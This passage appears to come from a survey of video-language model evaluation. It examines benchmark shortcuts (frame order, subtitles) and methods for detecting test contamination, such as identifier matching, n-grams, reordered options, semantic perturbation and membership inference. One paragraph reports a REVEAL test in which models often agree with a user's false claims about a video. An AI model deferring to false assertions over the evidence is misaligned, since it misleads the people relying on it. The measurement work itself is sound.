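Qwen3-VL's answers mostly match the movement shown in the pictures. Molmo2, an open model from another family, gives the opposite movement when the codes indicate it, even though the pictures are identical. On TempCompass, the two families gain about the same from seeing the full video instead of one frame, so neither the score nor that gain would reveal the difference. Rahman tested only models below 10 billion parameters, on two benchmarks of short clips, and the codes may affect larger models differently.

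A shuffle test can mislead if the software shuffles the pictures but leaves each frame its original code. Molmo2 can use those codes to recover the order, and Rahman found that restoring them repairs its accuracy. Its stable score would then wrongly suggest that the questions don't need order. Timestamps that stay attached to the frames can also reveal the original order. The safest method is to save the shuffled frames as a new video, so that codes and timestamps match the new order.

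Some models seem to lose information about frame order before they answer. Sethuraman and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of a Qwen model to tell forward clips from reversed ones. Accuracy was 73.1% at the output of the vision encoder, around 67% in the early layers of the language model, and 51% to 53% in the late layers, where chance is 50%. They conclude that the model's expectations about how events normally unfold override the visual signal. The experiment shows that simple classifiers can no longer read the signal in the late layers, but it doesn't establish the cause.

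In another REVEAL test, models had to spot faults that researchers had added to household videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 91.3% of the visual faults, such as a foreign object, but only 30.6% of the shuffled passages and missing stretches. Qwen2.5-VL-72B found 56.2% and 2.8% respectively, and people found 93% and 97%. A model that doesn't notice that a passage is shuffled can keep its score after shuffling, even on questions where a person would notice that something is wrong.

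### Subtitles and speech

Subtitles put much of a video's content into words, which a language model handles well. In *Video-MME-v2*'s tests, subtitles or sound raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 56.8% to 66.1% and GPT-5's from 44.7% to 55.6%. These gains don't show how much the models still needed the frames. Measuring that takes four runs: question only, subtitles only, frames only, and subtitles with frames. If a model does as well with subtitles alone as with both, the frames didn't improve its score. A model should get the Video-MME question about the departure for Yosemite right only when it has both.

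The *Video-MME-v2* team also compared models with and without a thinking mode, in which a model writes out reasoning before it answers. The changes in accuracy from switching it on, in points and with 64 frames per video, vary by model:

| Model | With subtitles | Without subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | +5.9 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +1.5 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | +5.4 | +8.1 |
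| KimiVL-16B | −4.9 | −5.0 |

The team concludes that thinking depends heavily on text and can hurt without subtitles. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, since all six Qwen3.5 models gained more from thinking with subtitles (4.8 to 7.0 points) than without (2.4 to 4.3). The evidence for the second is weaker. Qwen3-VL's two small losses were each fewer than 30 of the 3,200 questions, and KimiVL lost just as much with subtitles. Greater gains with subtitles are not necessarily a fault, since dialogue gives a model more facts to reason about.

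Text becomes a problem when a model relies on it over the picture. REVEAL tests this with a user who claims to be a video expert, describes something that didn't happen in the clip and asks the model to agree. People rejected 89.6% of the false claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro 78.9% and Qwen3-VL-235B 41.0%. Narration can also be wrong, so a benchmark with speech could include clips where the narration contradicts the picture.

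Subtitles are a shortcut only when a benchmark is meant to test vision. A benchmark of general video understanding should keep them, because few users want a model that ignores the words of a lecture. Benchmark makers can label each item by the evidence it needs (pictures, speech or both) and report accuracy for each group. They should also check the frames for captions that are part of the picture, because a model that reads text well can get the dialogue from them in a run meant to exclude subtitles.

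## Tracing test material in open training data

The tests described so far check for shortcuts in the benchmark. They can't establish whether a model trained on the benchmark's videos or questions. To find that out, a tester has to search the training data, which is possible only if the developer has published it. Most developers of leading models have not, so testers of those models have to rely on indirect methods.

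### How test material gets into training data

Benchmark makers often take clips from older public datasets, and model developers train on the same datasets. MVBench, for example, reuses clips from Charades, a collection of home videos of everyday activities. Charades is also a source for LLaVA-Video-178K, the training set whose questions GPT-4o wrote. EgoSchema's clips come from Ego4D, an archive of first-person recordings, and *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Ego4D among the training datasets for its open video model.

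Still images have the same problem. In *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), the developers compared their training data with 62 evaluations and removed 0.19% of the documents. Most of the matches involved benchmarks that share image sources with common training sets.

An instruction set, which pairs videos with questions and model answers, can leak a benchmark's questions as well as its footage. If a benchmark maker and the builder of an instruction set both ask GPT-4o to write questions about the same home video, each may get a question about what the man does after he puts down his laptop. A model trained on the instruction set would then have already seen a question much like the one on the test.

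Test material can also reach training data through online video. Video-MME's videos come from YouTube, and Clark and colleagues found some of the 500,000 videos used for several of their training sets through YouTube keyword searches.

The questions and answers can also leak as text when a web crawler collects a published copy. *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced copies of text benchmarks in web crawls and found that quizzes and newer benchmarks reuse the items, while blogs and research papers print them as examples. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes another route, in which developers build synthetic training data from benchmark problems.

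### What each kind of leak is worth

Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, distinguish leaks of a picture alone from leaks of a picture with its label. For video, the text can also leak without the footage:

| In the training data | What the model may have learned | Effect on a blind test |
|---|---|---|
| The video, perhaps with a caption | What happens in the clip | Usually none |
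| The question and answer as text | Which answer goes with the question | Higher score |
| The video with its question and answer | The answer, recalled from the footage or the wording | Higher score if the wording is enough |

A blind test usually misses a leak of the video alone, because the model needs to see the footage to recognise it. A one-frame test is also inconclusive, since a model may recognise the clip from that frame.

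When a text item leaks, its answer usually leaks too. Xu and colleagues searched web corpora for items from 24 text benchmarks and used a language model to classify the matches. In DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte corpus, 82.6% of the matched items appeared with the answer in the benchmark's own format, and 2.1% had the answer in ordinary prose. Another 10.9% had no answer, and 1% were false matches. In a crawl from January 2025, 30.2% of matches had no answer. None of the 24 benchmarks was a video benchmark. Quiz sites probably copy fewer video questions because they would also have to show the clip, so question files and research papers may be larger sources of leaked video items.

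Ramos and colleagues measured how leaked test images affect scores on ImageNet, a set of labelled photos. They tested OpenCLIP, a model trained on about 400 million web images. It correctly classified 67.7% of the 2,281 test images that had a near-copy in its training data, compared with 54.8% of a random sample of the same size. Some of that gap may be because widely copied photos show common things that are easy to recognise. The leaked images made up less than 5% of the test, so removing them lowered the overall score only from 54.2% to 53.5%.

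Leaked labels can also lower scores. ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's training set, got 96% of the near-copies right when the training and test labels agreed, and 31% when they differed. Some of the photos with conflicting labels are probably ambiguous and would be hard for any model. Still, the result suggests that training on one video dataset could lower a model's score on another if both use the same clip but give different answers.

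### Matching video identifiers

The easiest check is to look up the identifiers of all the benchmark's videos in the training set. Every YouTube video has an 11-character identifier, Ego4D gives each recording a unique code, and most academic datasets number their clips. File names need cleaning before the comparison. ActivityNet, a set of YouTube videos of human activities, puts "v_" in front of the YouTube identifier, and some datasets add start and end times.

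Testers should check training data for the source recording of each test clip, as well as for the clip itself. According to *LAION-BVD* (2026), a report on an open set of 13 million hours of video, the test clips in two common test sets come from a smaller number of YouTube videos: MSR-VTT's 1,000 clips come from 885 videos, and MSVD's 670 come from 522. If a model trains on the second minute of a video and is tested on the fifth, the clips share no frames but probably show the same people in the same room. On VSI-Bench, models had a small advantage when the test rooms also appeared in their training data.

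### Matching the wording

The usual tool for finding copied text is the n-gram, a run of *n* consecutive words, word pieces or characters. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, attribute its popularity to its speed and simplicity. Xu and colleagues take every 50-character string that starts at the beginning of a word in a test question and calculate

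overlap = strings found in the corpus / all strings in the question

They call a question clean if the overlap is below 20%, dirty if it is at least 80%, and suspicious in between.

Under this rule, a small edit can change a question's label. A 250-character question has about 34 such strings. If a web page copies the question but changes one word in the middle, about 9 of the strings no longer match. The overlap falls to roughly 74%, which moves the question from dirty to suspicious. Matching is also case-sensitive.

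Matching on shorter strings finds more edited copies but also produces more coincidental matches. *K2-Horizon* raised the length for questions from five word pieces to eight, and removed any document with a score of 0.85 or more. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical language models, first marks a training sample as a candidate if it shares a run of eight word pieces with a test item. A program then aligns the two texts and removes the sample if the normalized difference between them is at most 0.5.

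These settings suit exam questions better than video questions, which are often short and generic. "What is the man holding in his hand?" has 36 characters, too few for a 50-character match, and it could be about thousands of videos. In MM-AU, every item asks the same question. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares writing prompts, which also share stock phrases, so it counts an n-gram match only if both prompts also share something specific, such as a quoted title or a named entity. Its filter removed 27 of 12,999 training prompts. A similar rule could help with video questions, where the specific detail could be the video's identifier or an unusual answer option.

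N-gram matching misses paraphrases and translations, so some developers also compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text or picture, and similar inputs get similar numbers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on language models, describes a pipeline that used both methods to remove 20,671 training samples, about 0.09% of the data checked. Those samples matched 1,808 (6.0%) of the questions in 30 benchmarks.

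The share of test items found in the training data matters more for the score than the share of training data removed. If 6% of test items leaked and a model that would otherwise get 60% right has memorized all of them, its score rises by about 2.4 points. Developers often publish only the share of training data removed, which looks tiny even when the leak covers much of a benchmark.

### Matching the pictures

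Comparing frame embeddings can find copies of test videos that have been renamed. The tester embeds frames from the benchmark and training videos and flags pairs whose cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings, is above a threshold. For photos, Ramos and colleagues use thresholds of 0.98 for hard leaks (identical pictures) and 0.95 for soft leaks (nearly identical pictures, often of the same person or object in another pose). They found in OpenCLIP's training images hard or soft leaks of 4.6% of ImageNet's evaluation images and 10.7% of those in OpenImages, another photo dataset.

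The true rates are probably higher, because these thresholds miss most altered copies. Ramos and colleagues altered 5,000 photos in 18 ways, including crops, rotations, blurring and colour changes, and searched for the originals. They found every unaltered photo, but only 8% of the altered ones at a threshold of 0.98 and 16% at 0.95. Half of the alterations were rotations or colour changes, which are probably rare in copies of online videos, so a search may miss fewer copies that were only re-encoded. A re-uploaded video with cropped edges or a channel logo could still fall below the threshold.

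Lowering the threshold creates false matches, and their number grows with the number of pairs compared. At 0.95, the false-match rate was at most about 2 in 10 million pairs. Comparing one frame from each of Video-MME's 900 videos with one frame from each of LLaVA-Video-178K's 178,000 videos gives 160 million pairs and up to 33 false matches. Using ten frames per video gives a hundred times as many pairs and up to 3,300 false matches.

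One matching frame is therefore weak evidence. A tester can require several frames to match in the same order, which would allow a lower threshold for each frame. This would also find trimmed copies if the tester samples both videos densely enough to capture similar moments. The thresholds above come from photos and would need testing on video, where neighbouring frames look much alike, and so do talking heads.

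### How PREM filtered its training videos

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one of the more explicit protocols for video in *PREM*. PREM is a small memory module that attaches to an existing video model and helps it use more of a long video. They trained it on part of LLaVA-Video-178K and tested it on LongVideoBench, MLVU, Video-MME, EgoSchema, MVBench and LVBench.

Before training, they removed every sample whose video matched one in the six benchmarks. They compared standardized YouTube identifiers, Ego4D codes, the Charades clip numbers that MVBench reuses, and the benchmarks' own video labels. Files with the same name counted as different videos if they came from verified independent sources, which avoids false matches between datasets that both contain, say, a "video_0001".

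The final set had 6,430 videos and 17,849 questions, about 3.6% of the videos and 1.4% of the questions in LLaVA-Video-178K. It included 543 Charades videos, so the filter removed individual Charades clips and kept the rest. The paper's table covers only the videos that were kept, so it doesn't show how many the filter removed.

Zhong and colleagues report no overlap with the benchmarks, but their filter compares only video identifiers. A Video-MME video re-uploaded to YouTube would have a new identifier and pass the filter. So would a separate upload of a film scene that appears in a benchmark. The filter also doesn't compare questions, so a benchmark question attached to a different copy of its video would stay in the training data.

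The filter covers only the module's training data. The three base models stay frozen and keep whatever they learned earlier. One of them, LLaVA-Video-7B, was trained on LLaVA-Video-178K itself, including anything that PREM's filter would remove. This matters little for the paper's main comparison, since any leak in the base model helps it with and without the module. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the module raised the average score from 63.9% to 64.9%. The filter makes it less likely that the gain came from leaked videos, but it doesn't show that the 63.9% is free of contamination.

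### What other developers report

*Reinforcing Consistency in Video MLLMs with Structured Rewards* (2026) describes a similar audit with a weaker method. The researchers trained on 1,891 captioned clips from TemporalBench and compared their file names with those of 8,193 videos in six benchmarks, including Video-MME, MVBench and TVBench. They found no matches and concluded that direct reuse of test clips can't explain their gains. Comparing file names doesn't fully support that conclusion, because benchmark makers often rename clips they trim. A training set this small can also only adjust an existing model, and the audit doesn't cover the data that model was trained on earlier.

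Clark and colleagues took the 693 videos in their caption test from Vimeo to keep them separate from Molmo2's training videos, which come mostly from YouTube. This safeguard is simple and fairly strong, though some people post the same video on both sites.

For the public benchmarks, the list of training datasets is more useful. Clark and colleagues trained Molmo2 on data from NExT-QA, Perception Test and MotionBench, and they also report its scores on all three. They tested on the test or validation splits and presumably trained on the others, which is normal practice. This is contamination only if the splits share material, but Ramos and colleagues found shared material in all five image datasets they checked. Training on the same dataset can also teach a model the question writers' habits.

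The scores fit one or both of these explanations. The table compares Molmo2-8B with Qwen3-VL-8B on the six short-video benchmarks that Clark and colleagues report, in percent:

| Benchmark | In Molmo2's training mix | Molmo2-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Test | yes | 82.1 | 72.7 | +9.4 |
| MotionBench | yes | 62.2 | 56.9 | +5.3 |
| NExT-QA | yes | 86.2 | 83.4 | +2.8 |
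| MVBench | shares Charades as a source | 75.9 | 68.7 | +7.2 |
| TOMATO | not listed | 39.6 | 35.7 | +3.9 |
| TempCompass | not listed | 73.4 | 74.3 | −0.9 |

Molmo2's lead averages 5.8 points on the three benchmarks in its training mix and 1.5 points on the two that are neither in the mix nor known to share a source with it. Six benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern, and Qwen's developers may have trained on some of the same datasets. The comparison is possible only because Clark and colleagues published their list of training datasets.

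Even with Molmo2, a tester cannot search all the training data behind the 4B and 8B versions, because they start from Qwen3 language models, whose training text is not public. A third version, Molmo2-O-7B, starts from the fully open OLMo, so a tester can search its text data as well.

Many developers disclose less about their training data. *MVEB* (2026), a benchmark for models that turn videos into embeddings, compared the declared training datasets of 33 models with its own tasks. Fifteen models had trained on data from at least one task, and 11 had no declared overlap. The developers of the other seven did not name the datasets, so *MVEB* marked the overlap for those models as unknown instead of zero.

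### How much leaks raise video scores

There is very little evidence on how much leaked test videos affect scores. *LAION-BVD* removed the test examples whose YouTube identifiers appeared in its training data from MSR-VTT, MSVD and the action-recognition benchmark Kinetics-400. Scores on the remaining examples were about the same, and the paper concludes that the overlap didn't materially affect its results. However, comparing overall scores can miss a large effect. On ImageNet, a 13-point advantage on leaked images moved the overall score by less than a point. Comparing accuracy on the leaked and unleaked examples would be more sensitive. The check also covers only leaked videos, and the three video benchmarks don't use multiple-choice questions.

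There appears to be no published estimate of how many points leaked videos or questions add on a benchmark such as Video-MME or MVBench. Clark and colleagues released Molmo2's training data, so other researchers could produce one. They would search the data for the benchmark's videos and questions, retrain the model without the matches, and compare the two versions on the matched items. Using the same items for both versions controls for difficulty, but training even the smallest Molmo2 took about 11,000 GPU-hours. The comparison would also need many matched items, because with only 100 and accuracy near 60%, each version's score has a standard error of about 5 points.

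## Testing for contamination when the training data is secret

When a model's training data is secret, as with Gemini, GPT, Claude or Qwen, testers can only query the model and check its outputs for signs of memorization. Most methods compare its performance on a test item and on an altered copy. A model that has the skill the item tests should do about as well on both, so a lower score on the copy suggests memorization.

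Few researchers have tested for contamination on video when the training data is secret. The video evidence comes from a study of two Qwen models, a method called Vid-SME for detecting training videos, and two benchmarks about films. The evidence for MM-Detect, semantic perturbation and the detectors in a 2026 medical audit comes only from still images.

### LongVT's tests of Qwen models

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LongVT*, present a video model that finds short passages in long videos by cutting out clips and looking at them again. To justify building a new benchmark, they tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B had memorized existing ones. The no-visual test gave the models the questions without any frames. The rearranged-choices test included the video but moved the option texts to different letters, so the correct answer might change from A to B.

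The tests covered Video-MME and the three parts of Video-MMMU, which ask a model to pick out information from a lecture (perception), understand it (comprehension) and apply it to a new problem (adaptation). They also covered the researchers' own benchmark, VideoSIAH-Eval, which has 652 open-ended questions about 244 long videos. Accuracy is in percent:

| Model and test | Video-MME | Adaptation | Comprehension | Perception | VideoSIAH-Eval |
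|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, original | 64.3 | 35.7 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no visual | 40.1 | 27.0 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rearranged | 56.0 | 31.6 | 40.3 | 67.0 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, original | 69.3 | 40.7 | 60.3 | 71.3 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no visual | 44.1 | 35.1 | 39.3 | 46.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, rearranged | 69.0 | 38.7 | 47.7 | 69.3 | – |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models have probably memorized parts of the existing benchmarks. Both models score 40% or more on Video-MME without the video, where chance is about 25%. Luck seems even less likely to explain their Video-MMMU scores of 38% to 47%, because more than 90% of the comprehension and perception questions have ten options. The researchers put chance accuracy there at 10% to 16%. They read the drops in accuracy after rearranging the answer options as a sign that the models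 had memorized which letter was correct.

The rearranged-choices results support this only in part. Qwen3-VL had the higher no-visual score on Video-MME but lost only 0.3 points when the letters changed, so memorized letters can't explain much of its success. Its 12.6-point drop on comprehension is consistent with memorized letters. But Qwen2.5-VL gained 12.3 points on perception, about 37 of 300 questions, and losing a memorized letter can't raise a score. Whatever caused that gain may also have caused some of the drops.

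The largest Video-MME drop, 8.3 points for Qwen2.5-VL, is also hard to interpret because the paper labels the original score inconsistently. The contamination study lists 64.3% as a score without subtitles, but the main results list it as a score with them. If the original run had subtitles and the rearranged run did not, the missing subtitles would explain part of the drop.

Piercy and colleagues warn that a model may score above chance without the video because of language priors, flaws in the benchmark or contamination, and the score alone doesn't show which. Any single change to the input rules out only some of these causes, so they look for agreement among several tests. Video-MMMU illustrates the difficulty, because a model that knows the academic subject can rule out many of the ten options without having seen the question before.

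Alibaba released Qwen2.5-VL in January 2025, and Yang and colleagues published VideoSIAH-Eval that November, so the model can't have memorized the benchmark's questions. It still answered 12.7% of them correctly without the video. That is more than a third of its score with the video, and the questions have no answer options to guess from.

Yang and colleagues offer VideoSIAH-Eval as the clean alternative and cite Qwen3-VL's blind score of zero as proof of "zero leakage". But they also report that the model scored zero because it wrote repetitive code or refused to answer, and a model that had memorized the questions might also refuse when the video is missing. The benchmark is probably clean for both models anyway, because it was new.

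VideoSIAH-Eval is less clearly neutral for LongVT, because the pipeline that produced the benchmark also produced some of LongVT's training questions. LongVT beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from, by 8.2 points on VideoSIAH-Eval and by 2.7 points on Video-MME. The larger gain may come from LongVT's skill at finding short passages, which VideoSIAH-Eval tests, or it may come partly from training on questions written in the same way.

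### What memory and shortcuts each predict

Memory and shortcuts can both produce a high blind score, but they predict different results when a tester changes the items or the model.

| Change | If the model memorized the test | If the model uses a shortcut in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the options | Score falls if it memorized letters, but not if it memorized the text of the answers | Little change |
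| Reword the question and options | Score falls if its memory depends on the exact wording | Little change, unless the new wording removes the clue |
| Write new items in the same way about new videos | Score falls to what the model would get without memory | Score stays high, because the new items contain the same clues |
| Test a model trained before the benchmark's release | That model has no advantage on the published items | That model can use the clues too, as far as its ability allows |

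A drop in score after reordering or rewording is evidence of memorization, but a stable score doesn't rule it out. New parallel items separate memorization from ability better, provided they are written in the same way as the originals. If the new items have better distractors, every model will do worse on them, and the drop will look like memorization. A model trained before the original questions were written provides a check, since it can't have seen them. It may still have seen the videos, which are often years older than the questions.

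In this invented example, a benchmark of 1,000 four-option items came out in January 2025. A tester writes another 1,000 items in the same way and keeps them private. The tester then gives both sets, without the videos, to an older model that finished training in 2024 and a newer one that finished in 2026.

| Invented blind scores | Published items | New items |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 38% | 38% |
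| Newer model | 52% | 44% |

The older model does equally well on both sets, so the published items are no easier to guess. It had not memorized any of the test, so the 13 points by which it beats chance must come from wording or general knowledge. The newer model's score of 44% on the new items suggests that it is 6 points better than the older model at answering from text. It scores 8 points higher on the published items than on the new ones, as one would expect if it had memorized some of them. It would have got 44% of the memorized items right anyway, so each one adds only 0.56 of a correct answer on average, and 8 points correspond to about 140 memorized items.

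If the older model had instead scored 45% on the published items and 38% on the new ones, the published items would be about 7 points easier, and memorization would explain only about 1 point of the newer model's gap.

Such comparisons need many items. With 1,000 in each set, the standard error of the 8-point estimate is about 3 points. With 200 in each set, it is about 7 points, and the same gap would be weak evidence. The tester should also repeat the comparison with the videos included, to detect memorized footage.

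### MM-Detect: reordered options and masked captions

*Both Text and Images Leaked!* (Song, Lai and colleagues, 2024) introduces MM-Detect, a pair of tests for image benchmarks. The test for multiple-choice questions shuffles the options so that the correct one always changes position, then compares accuracy before and after.

The second test is for benchmarks in which a model has to caption a picture:

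1. Translate the reference caption into Chinese and back into English, which changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning.
2. Pick out the main nouns, verbs and adjectives in both versions and replace them with blanks.
3. Show the model the picture with each version and ask it to fill in the blanks.
4. Compare how often it finds the missing words in the original and in the reworded caption.

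A model can fill in a missing word such as "woods" because the picture shows trees. But if it can fill in missing words only when the rest of the sentence keeps its original wording, it was probably trained on that sentence.

Both tests measure the difference in accuracy across the benchmark and the share of items that the model answered correctly before the change and incorrectly after it. The second measure is meant to catch a leak too small to affect overall accuracy, but it is hard to interpret because models also change answers for reasons unrelated to memory, such as a preference for a particular answer position.

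To check the method, Song and colleagues contaminated models deliberately. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open image model, with 1,340 test questions from ScienceQA, a school science benchmark, added early, midway or late in the training data. Accuracy is in percent:

| Training data | Original options | Reordered options | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test questions | 61.4 | 61.5 | about 0 |
| Test questions added early | 71.5 | 68.1 | −3.4 |
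| Test questions added midway | 69.4 | 67.3 | −2.1 |
| Test questions added late | 70.2 | 66.9 | −3.3 |

Reordering the answers detects the leak but greatly underestimates its effect. The leaked questions raised accuracy by 9 points on average, and reordering removed only 3 of those points. The model had evidently memorized mostly the content of the answers, which it could still find under another letter. Rewording worked better on captions. Training on 1,000 leaked captions raised the model's score by 5.2 points, and only 1.1 points of that gain remained after rewording.

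Song and colleagues then tested twelve ordinary models on five image datasets and report contamination in both open and commercial models. The largest drop after reordering was 5.3 points, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ScienceQA's training questions. On the test questions, its accuracy fell by 2.4 points and most other models hardly changed. Song and colleagues classify a drop of at least 2.9 points as severe. But on MMStar, five of the twelve models gained between 2.8 and 5.2 points after reordering, which memorization can't explain. Since scores can change that much for other reasons, a threshold of 2.9 points looks too low.

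Song and colleagues also asked whether leaks could have reached the language models that some image models build on. They gave six of these language models MMStar's questions without the pictures and told them to answer "I don't know" if they did not know. Llama 2 answered 25.6% correctly, and the others 3% to 13%. The researchers took the correct answers as signs of leaked text, but a model that ignored the instruction and always guessed among four options would also score about 25%. Llama 2 came out in 2023 and can't have trained on MMStar, which dates from 2024. It could have seen some of the questions in the older benchmarks that MMStar draws on, but the result doesn't show that it did.

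### Semantic perturbation: a new picture with a new answer

Reordering leaves the picture and the correct answer the same, so a model can still match one to the other from memory. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, change both. In one of their examples, the original photo shows a speed limit sign, and the altered photo shows the same road with a different limit. A model that reads the sign gets both right, while a model that memorized the old answer gets the new one wrong. The method has five steps:

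1. Pick one of the wrong options at random and make it the new correct answer.
2. Have GPT-4o describe a version of the picture in which that answer would be true.
3. Give the description and an outline of the original picture to an image generator, which draws a new picture with the same layout.
4. Discard pictures that don't clearly support the new answer.
5. Compare the model's accuracy on the original and altered items.

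Park and colleagues treat any drop in score as a sign of contamination, because the altered items are no harder than the originals. The altered items are often easier, since the generator tends to make the important detail larger and clearer. The fourth step left only 440 of the 765 items in RealWorldQA, a benchmark of everyday photos, and about a third of the 1,500 in MMStar.

They contaminated LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B by training them on the test items one to three times. These are results on MMStar, in percent:

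| Model | Original items | Altered items |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, clean | 37.8 | 69.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained on the test three times with LoRA | 54.3 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 62.0 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, trained on the test three times without LoRA | 99.0 | 56.0 |

Every contaminated version scored 7 to 43 points lower on the altered items, while both clean models scored higher. The method also worked when Park and colleagues contaminated the models with reworded questions, although the smallest drop was about 1 point. It worked with real photos as well as generated pictures. They trained LLaVA on one photo from each pair in a set where the same question has a different answer for each photo. After three rounds, the model scored 98.6% on the photos it had seen and 53.1% on their partners, while the clean model scored about 66% on both.

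Other detectors failed on some of the same models. After training on the test three times, Qwen2-VL still answered 92.7% of the items correctly in every order of the options, so reordering would have missed much of the leak. A blind test missed the leak in LLaVA entirely. Three rounds of standard training on the test raised LLaVA's score with the pictures from 37.8% to 50.7% but lowered its score without them from 19.4% to 8.7%. A low blind score is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't trained on a benchmark. This further weakens the claim that VideoSIAH-Eval is clean, which rests on Qwen3-VL's blind score of zero.

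In most of these experiments, the models trained on little except the test. In a more realistic one, Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into a general training set of 665,000 samples and trained LLaVA on it for one pass. The contaminated model scored 51.8% on the original items and 50.0% on the altered ones, while the clean model scored 52.1% and 56.4%. The contaminated model's drop is only 8 questions out of 440, and the leak didn't inflate its score on the original items.

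The method needs a benchmark without text shortcuts, because an uncontaminated model that answers from the wording would also fail the altered items by repeating its original answer, which is now wrong. Park and colleagues chose RealWorldQA and MMStar partly for this reason. Most of the video benchmarks in the blind tests above have text shortcuts, so a tester would first have to remove the items that models can answer from text. The tester would then need edited or newly filmed clips in which the answer changes. When the answer depends on the order of events, making these clips is harder than changing one picture.

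### Membership inference and Vid-SME

Membership inference tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular example, usually from the probabilities the model gives to each next word. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on. The tester needs access to these probabilities, so the method mostly suits open-weight models.

*Vid-SME* (2025) introduced what its developers call the first such method designed for video models. It computes a Sharma–Mittal entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are. For probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the formula is

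*H* = [(Σ *p*ᵢ^*q*)^((1−*r*)/(1−*q*)) − 1] / (1 − *r*)

The settings *q* and *r* control how much weight likely and unlikely words get. As both approach 1, the formula becomes ordinary Shannon entropy. Vid-SME adapts these settings and computes the entropy with the frames in their natural order and in reverse. The reversed clip is presumably a comparison, since it contains the same pictures in an order the model is unlikely to have trained on.

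The developers tested Vid-SME on three video models they had trained themselves, so they knew which videos were in the training data. They report that it works well on these models, but that doesn't show it works on models whose makers mixed a few benchmark clips into a huge training set. It may also be less sensitive on models that barely react to frame order, which was true of several models in the shuffling tests.

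### A medical audit in which controls overturned the results

Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) show in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* how easily contamination detectors can mislead. They applied four detectors to open models and public benchmarks of questions about medical images, then ran the same analysis on BLIP-2, a general image model from 2023 with no documented training on medical questions. A detector that also flags BLIP-2 is probably measuring something other than contamination.

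Two of the detectors use Min-K%++, a membership score based on the words in an answer that the model predicts least well. One compares a model's score on each question with the median score of the other models, and flags the benchmark if the model exceeds the median by a wide margin on more than 5% of the questions. On SLAKE-En, a benchmark of questions about X-rays and scans, two models did so on about 24% of the questions. The other detector lists the 25 most suspiciously easy questions for each model and counts how many any two models have in common. The same two models had identical lists.

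In an earlier draft, Xu, Wu and Ryu took this as evidence that the two models shared training data. When they added BLIP-2 to the comparison, it exceeded the median on 19.8% of the questions, about the same as the original two models (19.2% and 19.6%), and its list of 25 was identical to theirs. Two other models in the comparison group gave unusually low scores across the whole benchmark, which pulled the median down and made the rest look suspicious, especially on questions with short answers such as yes or no. Xu, Wu and Ryu withdrew their interpretation and advise against using either detector without an outside control.

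Their third detector is the order test, which Oren and colleagues introduced for language models. A model that has never seen a benchmark should assign about the same probability to its questions in any order, so a higher probability for the published order suggests that the model trained on the file. The researchers compared the published order with 10,000 random ones. The test flagged LLaVA-OneVision on PathVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, but it also flagged BLIP-2. PathVQA's file seems to group questions by slide, and that grouping alone could make the published order more probable. Video benchmarks often list several questions about one video together, so they could produce the same artefact.

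The order test also found that Qwen2.5-VL preferred SLAKE-En's published order (p = 0.0005), while BLIP-2 and a second general model did not. This result held up when the researchers put the questions into a different fixed order, unrelated to the published one, and Qwen2.5-VL showed no preference for it. On a public copy of OmniMedVQA, a larger medical set, five models preferred the published order and BLIP-2 did not. That copy contains only training questions, so some developers may have trained on it, as intended.

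The fourth detector searches a public collection of 1.85 million medical figures for near-copies of the test images. It flagged about a fifth of the images in SLAKE-En. The researchers compared all 20 flagged images with their matches by eye and found at most one possible duplicate. The other matches were the same kind of scan from different patients.

The control is weaker than the researchers suggest. They write that BLIP-2 can't have seen medical questions, but it is newer than the three main benchmarks, SLAKE, PathVQA and VQA-RAD, all public by 2021. The claim rests on the lack of any documented medical training. A model that finished training before the benchmarks came out would be a better control.

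### Answering film questions from the title

Films allow a more direct test, because a tester can name the film and withhold the footage. Bamman, Chang and colleagues wrote 779 four-option questions about 61 films that are probably in the public domain (*Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, 2026). They gave three leading models each question with only the film's title and year. Claude Opus 4.7 got 40.7% right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 39.4% and GPT-5.5 38.8%, where chance is 25%. On a 2025 film benchmark by Zaranis and colleagues, which they also cite, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.3% from title and release date alone, where chance is 50%.

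Bamman and colleagues call this "test data contamination". Under the narrower definition used here, it is mostly a shortcut through general knowledge. The researchers had only just written the questions, so the models can't have memorized the answers. But the training data presumably included reviews, plot summaries and essays about the films. The models did better on symbolism and on how a film portrays social groups, which critics often discuss, and worse on specific visual details.

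The title-only score may also reflect clues in the wording of the questions, since a model can sometimes find the right option without knowing the film. Running the questions without the title would show how much the title adds. Running them with the wrong title would show whether the models rely on it enough to be misled.

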